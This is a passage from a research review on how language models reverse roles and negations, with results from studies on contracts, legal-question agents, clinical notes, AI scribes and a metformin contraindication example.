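The researchers tested six small models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained and tested one in four ways, which gave nine setups in all. All nine did worse on passives than on actives in the first two experiments. In a third experiment, the sentences described people blorking drinks, so a model could treat "blork" as another word for "drink". Three setups did not do reliably worse on passives this time, and a fourth did better on them than on actives. These small models apparently handled the passive of a new verb by treating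 it like verbs they had already learned. That should matter less for "indemnify", which is common in legal text, than for a rare technical verb.

### Implausible sentences

A model that relies on plausibility will misread sentences that describe unlikely events. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) tested whether distraction makes this worse. They paired plausible statements, such as "The bartender blended the cocktail", with implausible ones, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". They added two more statements to each sentence and asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?"

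The researchers gave each model three versions of the task. In the first, the model read the sentence alone. In the second, they inserted sums between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and told the model to ignore them. In the third and hardest, the model had to solve the sums and answer the question. The researchers excluded sentence types that a model could not read reliably without the sums, and trials where it got the sums wrong.

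The seven models fell into three groups. In four of the six sentence types, GPT-4o lost accuracy on implausible sentences mainly when it had to solve the sums. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same pattern, but their accuracy stayed close to 100 percent throughout. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally lost accuracy when the sums were present, whether or not they had to solve them.

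Emura and Sugawara compare the effect of the sums to a load on human working memory. That comparison fits GPT-4o, but for the last four models the broken-up text alone seems to have been enough to cause the errors.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini failed most often on dative sentences, which describe giving or sending, such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", and on similar sentences with "for". GPT-4o also often failed on passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Without the small words, these sentences become "chef sent friend gift" and "bartender blended cocktail", which both describe plausible events in the usual word order. The models apparently relied on the main words and gave too little weight to "to", "was" and "by". A tendency to answer "yes" may also explain part of the result, since errors were more common when the correct answer was "no".

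The researchers gave people a shorter version of the test with single-digit sums. They recruited 33 and kept the data from the 14 who met the same standards as the models.

| Task | Plausible sentences | Implausible sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 95% | 92% |
| Sums to ignore | 88% | 84% |
| Sums to solve | 82% | 75% |

Calculated from unrounded figures, the gap widened from 2.5 points when the sentence appeared alone to 6.4 points when it came with sums to solve. The sample was too small for a significance test, but earlier research also found that people under strain misread implausible sentences more often.

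Those experiments concern reading, but when a model writes, the probabilities it gives to different words matter more. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs such as "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake". The first event is unlikely and the second is impossible, but "brake" is more closely related to "car". On pairs like this, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and larger models were often worse than smaller ones. The models had no chat training and the sentences did not swap roles, but the result suggests that when a model generates the noun after "by", the noun's association with other words in the sentence can outweigh whether it could perform the action.

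### Nested sentences

Long sentences often place one clause inside another, which separates a participant from its verb. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) studies an extreme form of this called centre-embedding. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two. The dataset contains 360 sentences, half of them plausible, with one to six nested clauses each, and 9,720 questions about them.

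One study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80 percent with one nested clause to between 24 and 52 percent with six. The models correctly identified who did something to a given participant in 74.6 percent of plausible cases and 59.5 percent of implausible ones. For questions about what a participant did, the figures were 78.8 and 51.2 percent.

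The following table shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on these two kinds of question combined.

| Nested clauses | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
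| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Claude's accuracy on plausible sentences hardly changed after the second level, while its accuracy on implausible ones kept falling. It seems to have relied more on plausibility as the grammar became harder to follow. Reasoning removed most of this gap for Claude, but it helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. Plausibility could still influence answers when models reasoned. In one case, Gemini's written reasoning paired a bicycle with "cycled around" because that made sense, although the grammar paired it with "orbited".

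Plausibility may not explain the whole gap. The two sets of sentences used different nouns and verbs, and the implausible set contained many clumsy verbs, such as "neighed at" and "pedaled past". On questions about the consequences of a participant's involvement, models did slightly better with implausible sentences, scoring 20.4 percent compared with 14.8 percent for plausible ones. A pilot with 24 people found no consistent pattern, but it used only one sentence of each kind at each of four levels.

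### What this predicts for contracts

None of these experiments used contracts, so what they imply for contracts is an inference and not a finding. The risk of a role inversion is probably highest where a clause runs against the usual pattern. Suppose that in most of the supply contracts in a model's training data, the supplier indemnifies the customer. A new contract provides the opposite:

> The Supplier shall be indemnified by the Customer against claims that users whom the Customer has authorised bring.

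A reader who takes the first-named party as the agent will conclude that the Supplier pays, and so will one who assumes the usual arrangement. Both shortcuts give the wrong reading, as they do for "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". The pull towards the usual reading may be weaker in the clause, because a customer indemnifying a supplier is far less strange than a cocktail blending a bartender.

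Long, passive and nested clauses should add to the risk, especially when a model answers without reasoning. Contracts often nest clauses one or two levels deep, but seldom six. At one or two levels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap was only 4 to 7 points. Cross-references and bracketed definitions also interrupt a clause, perhaps a little like the sums that four of Emura and Sugawara's models failed to ignore.

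Models may also confuse parties whose names look alike, such as "lessor" (the landlord) and "lessee" (the tenant). This explanation has the weakest evidence, because none of the studies varied how similar the names were. In *ROLECUE*, the participants' descriptions differed only in a colour, and the three largest models still read every English passive correctly, but a lease that repeats both names dozens of times is a harder case.

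The effect may be small. The reasoning models in the dual-task study made few errors, and large models rarely reversed a relation when Kochelka and colleagues had them restate short facts.

A direct test would start from real indemnity clauses. Researchers could count which party usually pays in a large collection of contracts, then write matched versions of each clause that vary who pays, whether the wording is active or passive, how deeply it is nested and how similar the parties' names are. Models would summarise each version, with and without reasoning, and lawyers would check which party pays in each summary. This would measure the errors models make when summarising rather than their ability to detect planted errors.

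If plausibility is the cause, models should turn unusual clauses into usual ones much more often than the reverse. Similar rates in both directions would point to a more general difficulty with roles. The test would have to be large, because the errors may be rare. If models swapped the parties in 0.5 percent of usual clauses and 1 percent of unusual ones, researchers would need about 4,700 summaries of each kind of clause for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

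## What happens with contracts and other legal documents?

No published study appears to count how often models swap the parties when they summarise contracts. The evidence on legal documents comes from related tasks, and it includes both errors that models make and errors that researchers insert deliberately.

Two of the tests use unaltered documents, so any mistake comes from the model. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) tests whether a model can tell if a contract supports a given statement. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks AI agents' answers to legal questions for errors.

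In the other tests, researchers put errors into a document and ask a model to find them. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) and *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) use contracts. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses financial documents, some of which are contracts. (Baral's *LEXFLIP* also uses planted errors, but to test automatic scores.) These tests measure proofreading, and a model that proofreads poorly may still summarise a contract faithfully.

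### Negation by exception

ContractNLI consists of 607 non-disclosure agreements, in which a company promises to keep someone else's information secret. Annotators compared every agreement with the same 17 statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination," and recorded whether the agreement entails, contradicts or does not mention each one. Choosing between these three options is called natural language inference, or NLI.

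Koreeda and Manning name "negations by exceptions" as one of the things that make contracts hard for models. An imaginary clause shows the problem:

> The Recipient shall not disclose Confidential Information to any person, except to those of its employees who need it for the Project.

Suppose the statement is "The Recipient may share some Confidential Information with some of its employees." The statement is true because the clause prohibits sharing with "any person" but then makes an exception for certain employees. A model that gives too much weight to "shall not" will judge the statement false.

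Exceptions can also take away what a clause seems to grant. Non-disclosure agreements often define Confidential Information as everything the other side provides, "other than" what the Recipient already knew. The statement "The Recipient must keep secret everything it receives" fits the broad definition, but the exclusion makes it false. The clause doesn't contain the word "not", so a model has to recognize "other than" as a negation.

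Some statements in *LOGicalThought* (2025) have their own exceptions. For example, one statement is that the recipient gains no rights over the secret information unless the two sides change the agreement in writing. A model then has to compare that exception with any in the contract.

### How well current models read these contracts

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models and Jev, a system that chooses from fixed answers, on the 123 contracts in the ContractNLI test set. Each system had to label all 17 statements about a contract at once. The scores cover every kind of clause, whether or not it contains exceptions.

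Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 83.2 percent of labels correct. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored between 81.8 and 82.6 percent, too close to Gemini 3.1 Pro to rank with confidence. GPT-6 Astra cost about 9 cents per contract, 68 times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash, without doing any better.

If stronger models score no higher, something other than reading ability may be limiting the scores. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) retrained Koreeda and Manning's original system, a version of BERT that learns from labelled ContractNLI contracts. It scored 86.9 percent, higher than any model in either study that worked from instructions alone. It probably did better because it had learned how the annotators used the three labels, including how they distinguished a contract that contradicts a statement from one that does not mention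 it.

An accuracy score also combines inversions with milder mistakes, such as claiming that a contract supports a statement it doesn't mention. Counting inversions means counting only the cases where the contract supports or contradicts a statement and the model gives the opposite answer.

Baratov and colleagues published the necessary breakdown for ten open models. They used compressed versions that run on fairly cheap hardware, and averaged the results of three runs. The test has 2,091 pairs, each made up of a contract and a statement. The contract supports the statement in 968 pairs and contradicts it in 220. The last three columns of the table are percentages calculated from their counts.

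| Model | All labels correct | Contradicted statements labelled as supported | Supported statements labelled as contradicted | Reversed in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.8% | 25% | 4% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74.6% | 24% | 4% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.2% | 23% | 3% | 7.1% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 57.5% | 68% | 6% | 17.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 68.2% | 23% | 6% | 9.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72.0% | 15% | 6% | 7.6% |
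| Qwen3.5 4B | 74.1% | 19% | 7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 75.9% | 20% | 6% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.3% | 20% | 6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 76.0% | 21% | 5% | 7.7% |

Nine of the ten models reversed between 7 and 10 percent of the statements that the contract settles. This is the closest we have to a measured rate of spontaneous inversion in contracts. Kochelka and colleagues found a much lower rate, 0.4 to 2.9 percent, when models restated short lists of facts. The two studies used different models and very different texts, but the gap fits the expectation that answering questions about a document is riskier than restating it.

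The smallest Gemma model, Gemma 4 E2B, gave 653 wrong or unusable answers. The larger Gemma 4 26B, which also reasoned before answering, gave 392, but reversals fell only from 95 to 84. Most of the improvement came from recognising when a contract doesn't mention something.

All ten models were more likely to call a contradicted statement supported than to call a supported statement contradicted. They may lean towards agreeing with whatever statement they see, as some models lean towards answering "yes". When a model makes this error, it reports a freedom that the contract denies if the statement describes a permission, or a restriction that the contract doesn't impose if the statement describes a prohibition.

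These rates call for caution because the test uses the same 17 statements for every contract. If a model interprets one statement differently from the annotators, the disagreement can recur across contracts and be counted as dozens of separate inversions. Jev's errors suggest that this can happen. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked Jev about one statement for each of 93 contracts. For six contracts, the statement was about the absence of rights, and Jev gave the same wrong answer every time for four of them.

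The scores may not carry over to other legal documents either. Baratov and colleagues also asked the models to decide whether a law and a set of circumstances support a statement in a will, refute it or have no bearing on it. Gemma 4 26B, their best model on non-disclosure agreements, scored 68.5 percent on wills from Tennessee, while Qwen3.6 35B scored 81.8 percent.

### Do confidence and repetition give a warning?

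A reversed answer would do less harm if it came with some sign of low confidence. Baratov and colleagues tested whether models assigned lower probabilities to their wrong labels than to their right ones. For contradicted statements, only the two smallest Gemma models, out of ten models tested, did so reliably.

Zhang and colleagues tested repetition by asking four systems about one statement in each of 93 contracts, twelve times per statement, varying which other statements were visible and which labels the model had to return. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times for 76 statements, and six of those answers were wrong. Among the statements that the other systems answered consistently, GPT-5.6 Terra was wrong on eight of 72, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 11 of 77 and Jev on 17 of 84. Taking a majority vote among three answers changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point, sometimes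 for the worse, because a vote can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

Some answers did depend on how the researchers presented the question. In an earlier round with 30 contracts, they asked for all 17 labels and moved the one they were scoring from first place to last, keeping the contract and the statement the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 of 90 answers, and 12 of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

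Sonnet 5 also had trouble with contradicted statements, labelling them correctly in 66 percent of attempts, compared with 85 percent for all statements. But only 13 of the 93 statements were contradicted, and its wrong answers may include "not mentioned" as well as reversals.

### Swapped parties in legal answers and summaries

ContractNLI does not separate errors about parties from errors about negation, but LexAgentHallu has a category for errors about parties. Zhou and colleagues tested AI agents (models that work in several steps and can use tools such as a statute search) on 3,414 questions about Chinese law and sorted the errors into 27 kinds. One kind, "party confusion", covers mixing up who the parties are, their positions in a case, or their rights and duties. Their examples include reversing Party A and Party B, and treating a representative as the person they represent.

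Other categories contain inversions under different names. In an "element–fact mismatch", the model states a rule correctly but applies it to the wrong facts. In the example, a rule protects someone who acted in good faith, and the model makes a polarity error by treating the person as unaware of a problem that, according to the question, they knew about. "Exception omission" means leaving out an exception that decides the outcome, which can make a lawful act appear unlawful.

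The study's headline error rates are high, but they do not measure any of these errors separately. In the best setup, Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one error in 89.0 percent of its attempts. This figure combines party confusion with 26 other kinds of error, from inventing a statute to choosing the wrong search tool.

The questions were also unusually hard by design. For questions with fixed answers, Zhou and colleagues ran six models four times each and kept only the questions that every model got wrong every time. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how models perform on ordinary legal questions. A model marked the answers, and human experts agreed with 86.9 percent of the marking decisions they checked.

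When the agent correctly answered questions with fixed answers, its work still contained at least one legal or factual error an average of 68 percent of the time. A lawyer who checks only the conclusion could therefore miss a reversed fact or rule in the reasoning and later rely on it for something else.

The closest work on summaries is *What to Read in a Contract?* (2022), which studies summaries written for one party at a time. These summaries cover what that party must, may and must not do, so swapping the parties would defeat their purpose. But the paper measures how well a system selects and ranks relevant material for each party, which would not reveal a rewritten sentence that assigns the Supplier's duty to the Customer. Counting such swaps would require someone to compare each summary sentence with its source clause and record who owes what to whom.

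### Finding planted errors

CLAUSE contains more than 7,500 altered contracts. Roy Choudhury and colleagues used language models to insert nearly 24,000 flaws into contracts from ContractNLI and from CUAD, another contract collection. The flaws are of five types: ambiguity, omission, misused terminology, structural flaws and inconsistency. Each type is split into two categories, making ten in all, according to whether the altered text conflicts with another part of the contract or with the law.

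None of the ten specifically covers inversions. The closest is inconsistency within the contract, where two sections impose duties or terms that cannot both hold. Dropping a "not" from one of two related clauses could create such a conflict, but so could changing a date.

In the simplest task, four models read a mix of altered and original contracts and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each contained any discrepancies. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall, the share of altered contracts that it flagged, averaged 92 percent over the ten categories. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that were right, averaged only 48 percent.

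Recall of 92 percent with accuracy of 48 percent means that the model called nearly every contract flawed. In a set of 100 altered contracts and 100 originals, which is close to the actual balance, 48 percent accuracy is 96 right answers. Of those, 92 would be altered contracts that the model flagged, so it would correctly pass only four originals and flag the other 96. A program that always answered "Yes" would have scored slightly higher on both measures, with 100 percent recall and 50 percent accuracy.

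The following table applies the same calculation to the other models, using the CUAD results for inconsistencies within a contract. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, recall and precision (the share of flagged contracts that had been altered).

| Model | Accuracy | Altered contracts flagged | Original contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34.5% | 52% | 83% |
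| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.1% | 90% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9% | 69% | 88% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged altered contracts more often than originals, and only slightly. GPT-4o mini flagged originals far more often than altered ones. Failure to notice the planted errors doesn't easily explain this, because a model that missed them should flag both groups about equally. Perhaps the two sets of files differed in some other way that influenced the answers.

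The originals may also have contained real flaws. Long commercial contracts often have a broken cross-reference or an undefined term, and the test would then mark a correct "Yes" as wrong. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that models often miss subtle errors, but the yes-or-no results show at least as clearly that these four models raised too many false alarms. All four are well behind the models available at the end of 2026.

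### Models and human reviewers

FinED-Bench, a test by He and colleagues, required models to pick out the faulty sentence and name the type of error, rather than just answer yes or no. It has 973 mainly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. GPT-4o generated and screened the errors, and five human experts checked the results. In contracts and other legal documents, the planted errors included conflicting clauses, wrong legal references and ambiguous wording.

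The best model, GPT-4o, scored 48 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the human reviewers scored 64 percent. The table shows precision and recall separately. Reasoning errors, such as contradictory clauses or a growth rate that doesn't match a table, are those a reader can find only by connecting different parts of a document.

| Type of error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: reports that were right | People: errors found | People: reports that were right |
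|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found a larger share of the errors than the human reviewers in all three groups. It scored lower than they did because most of its reports were wrong, including more than 70 percent of those about reasoning errors. In some of these, GPT-4o may have identified a faulty sentence but given the wrong type of error. It may also have had an advantage in finding errors that it had written itself.

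Someone checking a contract can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but a missed inversion may cost a lot of money. A model like this could still be useful to a reviewer who is willing to check every report, though after many false alarms the reviewer may stop looking carefully. Length is also a problem, because many commercial contracts are long and scores fell from 40 to 17 percent as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words.

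He and colleagues tested no model newer than 2025. A more recent benchmark, ContractScrub (August 2026), tests a similar skill. "Scrubbing" is the last check of a contract before the parties sign it, when a lawyer looks for misused defined terms, wrong references and inconsistent wording. Experienced lawyers wrote the test contracts by hand.

Bang and colleagues report that only one leading model reached an average recall of 0.75, meaning that it found about three-quarters of the errors when every category counts equally. The *ContractScrub* abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning reports only one model above 0.60. The later version's figure may be higher because it includes newer models, which would suggest that models are improving at this task.

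Some of these errors are close to role inversions. A defined term is a contract's label for a party or thing, such as "Disclosing Party" for the company that provides information and "Receiving Party" for the one that must protect it. Using one term in place of the other can put the duty of secrecy on the wrong company.

Average recall does not show how many errors of this kind the models found. A model could do well on broken references, where it can check whether clause 14.2 exists, and badly on party names, where it has to work out who should owe the duty. Recall also does not count false alarms, which were the main weakness of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in the other tests.

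Reviewers also can't catch every role reversal by reading the contract alone. Suppose clause 8 should make the Supplier indemnify the Customer, but a drafting error reverses them. If clause 9 refers to "the Supplier's duty to indemnify under clause 8", the two clauses conflict and a careful reader can spot the mistake. Without that reference, "The Customer shall indemnify the Supplier" looks like a normal promise, and only an earlier draft or some other record of what the parties agreed would show that it is wrong.

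## What happens with drug labels and clinical records?

Researchers have counted the negation errors that models themselves make in clinical notes, which they have not done for contracts. Reviewers can check every sentence of a note against a transcript of what the doctor and patient said, so they don't need to plant errors. There is less evidence on drug labels because most tests count wrong answers without separating reversals from other errors.

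### Negation errors in consultation notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used GPT-4 to write notes from 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations in which actors played the patients. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, which produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

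The reviewers marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They found 191 hallucinations of four types, which made up 1.47 percent of all sentences.

| Type | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 | An urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned |
| Negation | 56 | "No other significant symptoms", for a patient who reported tiredness and feeling hot |
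| Mixed-up context | 33 | A cough and breathlessness that both began two weeks ago, although the cough began earlier |
| Invented cause | 20 | Chest pain that was "possibly stress related", a link the doctor had not made |

The 56 negation errors amount to 0.43 percent of sentences. The average note had 29 sentences, so there was about one error for every eight notes. Fewer than one in eight notes may have contained an error, because some may have had several.

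Asgari and colleagues considered negation errors the most concerning type. Most were in the plan, the part of a note that covers treatment, tests and follow-up, and they contradicted what the doctor or patient had said.

Not all 56 were clearly inversions, because the category includes events that someone mentioned but the note omitted. One example is the sentence "She has not had any surgeries or hospitalisations", about a patient with an earlier attendance for a peanut allergy. This is a reversal only if the attendance counts as a hospitalisation.

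Some false negatives also counted as fabrication. One note included "No stiffness or loss of motion in joints", although the conversation had covered only the neck. The transcript has no statement about the other joints to reverse, so this isn't an inversion, but it could mislead a doctor in the same way.

The 0.43 percent figure has other limits. It comes from one version of GPT-4, released in June 2023. The researchers used the same 25 transcripts throughout, so one confusing exchange could have caused the same error many times. Clinicians wrote the notes in one of the 18 experiments, so the total apparently includes some human errors. Most sentences in a note may also contain no negative statement, which would make the error rate per negative statement higher.

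### How the prompt and procedure changed the results

Results also varied widely between experiments, which the pooled figure does not show. The table shows four of these experiments, each with 25 notes. A major error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

| Procedure | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
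| Structured prompt with revised template and style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Fixed output fields with detailed style rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |
| Extracting facts first, then writing the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The revised prompt told the model to include "ALL important negations", to always document whether the patient had drug allergies, and to mark a problem's status as unknown if the transcript didn't give it. Asking for negations should reduce omissions, but it also gives the model more chances to write a false one, unless it can answer "unknown".

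The revised prompt produced fewer omissions than the team's original prompt but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. The researchers did not report how many of the extra hallucinations were negation errors.

The results were much worse when GPT-4 first extracted facts from the transcript as short statements and then wrote the note from those statements. This experiment produced 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations, more than a quarter of the study's total. Excluding it would noticeably lower the pooled rate.

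The result is surprising because splitting a text into simple facts seems likely to reduce a model's errors. One possible explanation is that the meaning of a spoken negative often depends on the question before it. If a doctor asks "Any allergies?" and the patient replies "Nothing", neither line alone states that the patient has no allergies. The second step works from the extracted facts, so a mistake in extraction would carry through to the note. But the experiments also used different prompts, so the extraction step may not explain the whole increase.

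In two other experiments, the researchers had the model review and revise its own draft. Compared with the revised prompt alone, this slightly reduced major omissions and minor hallucinations. Clinicians' notes had slightly more major hallucinations but fewer omissions than GPT-4's notes with the revised prompt.

### Summaries of written records

A hospital note is easier to summarise than a conversation in one respect, because a doctor has already written down the findings. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the notes from 100 real emergency visits. They separated inaccuracies, which contradict the original note, from hallucinations, which have no counterpart in it, and this makes inversions easier to find.

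Ten of the 100 summaries contained an inaccuracy, and the researchers described each kind. At least three were polarity errors:

- GPT-4 reported a positive result for a HINTS examination, a check of eye movements that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem, when the result was negative.
- It reported a scan of the pelvis as normal when it was not.
- It reported that a patient had received paracetamol in the department, when a doctor had prescribed it but the patient never got it.

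The other inaccuracies included describing a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker, and presenting an interim plan as the final one. GPT-3.5, the older model in the study, made inaccurate statements in 36 summaries.

Three polarity errors in 100 summaries is well below the about 12 per 100 notes that Asgari and colleagues found with the same version of GPT-4. The written source may explain part of the gap, and so may the definitions, since Asgari's category includes omissions.

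An emergency doctor scored the potential harm of each error in the GPT-4 summaries from 0 to 7. The average was 0.70 for inaccuracies, 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations. These averages are low because most errors were harmless, and an average over ten inaccuracies reveals little about how harmful a rare one could be.

### AI scribes in 2026

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. The set included all 57 consultations from the collection that Asgari's team took its 25 from, plus American consultations and some that the researchers wrote themselves. Two scribes worked from audio and the third from a transcript. The companies did not disclose which models or versions they used.

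The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to search the 565 notes for errors, with a separate search for each of 11 kinds and a final open search. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each suspected error that had been rated important enough in the search, and a third model settled disagreements.

The search for reversed polarity produced 167 suspected errors, of which the reviewing models upheld 24. That is about four for every 100 notes.

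This number depends heavily on how strict the reviewing models were. They were instructed to reject a suspected error if they could defend the note at all. When Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of the notes and asked Claude Opus 5 only whether a reasonable reviewer would want a correction, the share of suspected errors upheld rose from 9 to 79 percent.

The lenient review upheld 63 to 94 percent of suspected errors in every category with enough cases to compare, and polarity must be one of those categories. At those rates, the 167 suspected polarity errors would yield roughly 19 to 28 upheld errors per 100 notes. Asgari's figure of 12 per 100 lies between the strict and lenient estimates.

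Doctors' judgements suggest that the strict figure is too low. Two clinicians reviewed 13 suspected errors of various kinds that the models had rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. They didn't know which ones the models had rejected. But they also accepted nearly everything else they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with any suspected error.

Some inversions also fell outside the polarity count. In one consultation, a doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two scribes still recorded the splint as treatment given. Fox and colleagues treat this as a new kind of error, because the scribe neither invented the splint nor misread a simple denial. It is still an inversion in the sense used here, because the notes record a treatment that the doctor ruled out.

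The scribes also turned plans into completed actions, an error related to modality flips. In one case, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as done that day. A doctor who trusts the note may never order the test.

### False denials

Several of these errors are false denials, in which the note records a symptom or abnormality as absent when it was present. In the scribe study, a patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found swelling and redness, but the note said the patient denied both. False denials accounted for 16 of the confirmed findings, although these came from only four consultations and more than one search may have found the same error. "No other significant symptoms" and the pelvic scan reported as normal are also false denials.

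*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that uses video as well as sound to record patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. In one error, it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

Models can therefore reverse a statement by adding a negative as well as by dropping one. None of these studies compares the two errors, so false denials may just be easier to notice. Models have many chances to write false denials in clinical notes, because doctors routinely list symptoms that a patient does not have. A blanket phrase such as "no other symptoms" or "nil known" is also false if the model has overlooked something it covers.

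A false denial, such as "no known allergies" in the record of a patient who has one, can do more harm than an omission. The next doctor has a reason to ask about allergies if the record doesn't mention them, but a denial makes the question appear settled.

### Statements credited to the wrong person

Role inversions in clinical notes often happen because a scribe attributes speech to the wrong person, rather than through the grammatical confusions described earlier. The scribe has to divide the recording into stretches of speech, group them by voice and decide which voice is the patient's. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, explains that a mistake in this process can change the meaning even when every word is transcribed correctly. The note may present a doctor's question as something the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's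 own. Earlier studies of speech software, cited in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, found that the software assigned 1.8 to 13.9 percent of words to the wrong speaker.

In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors described a draft that gave a patient the transplant history of the patient's spouse. Another draft included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy orders, which the AI scribe had picked up when a nurse came into the room.

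Fox and colleagues searched for statements attributed to the wrong person or source. The reviewing models upheld 28 of 135 suspected errors, a rate of about five upheld errors per 100 notes. One scribe attributed a cancer to the patient's mother instead of the maternal grandmother, which changes the patient's own estimated risk because a mother is a closer relative. But all 18 errors about relatives involved one family history, from one consultation and one scribe, so the average of five per 100 may not reflect the rate in ordinary visits.

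Feedback from doctors shows that these errors also occur in routine use. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors in a large American hospital system sent about one AI scribe. They grouped the 390 comments related to safety by topic. One group of 37 comments (9.5 percent) concerned misattributed statements and mistaken identities, including confusion between the histories of patients and their carers.

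The 9.5 percent figure is not the share of all notes with such an error, because doctors commented on fewer than 1 percent of the 50,123 visits. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one of the others sent 151 comments. Doctors may also correct an error without reporting it, or miss it altogether.

### A contraindication with a threshold

A drug label is the official instructions for doctors on using a medicine. One of its most important parts lists contraindications, the circumstances in which a patient must not take the drug, and many of these depend on a number.

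Metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, is a good example. The kidneys remove the drug from the body. If they work badly, the drug can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Healthy young adults usually have an eGFR of 90 or more. Under the US label, patients with an eGFR below 30 must not take metformin.

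The table shows what happens to two patients when one word of that rule changes.

| Version of the rule | Patient with eGFR of 25 | Patient with eGFR of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use metformin if eGFR is below 30. | Must not take it | May take it |
| Do not use metformin if eGFR is **above** 30. | May take it | Must not take it |
| Do not use metformin **unless** eGFR is below 30. | May take it | Must not take it |
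| Use metformin if eGFR is below 30. | Should take it | No rule |

As with the supplier clause, two changes can cancel each other out. "Do not use metformin unless eGFR is above 30" is a fair paraphrase, except that it excludes a patient whose eGFR is exactly 30.

Under the label, doctors also should not normally start metformin in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45. If a patient already takes it and their eGFR falls below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. A summary that leaves out the word "start" turns this into advice against any use in that range. A patient with an eGFR of 40 might then stop a drug that is controlling their diabetes.

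Changes to the label may also cause errors. Until 2016, US metformin labels ruled out the drug for patients with high creatinine, a waste product that rises in the blood as the kidneys fail. Now a low eGFR rules it out. A model that has learned from both versions could combine the new measure with the old direction and produce the second row of the table. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check when testing models on metformin.

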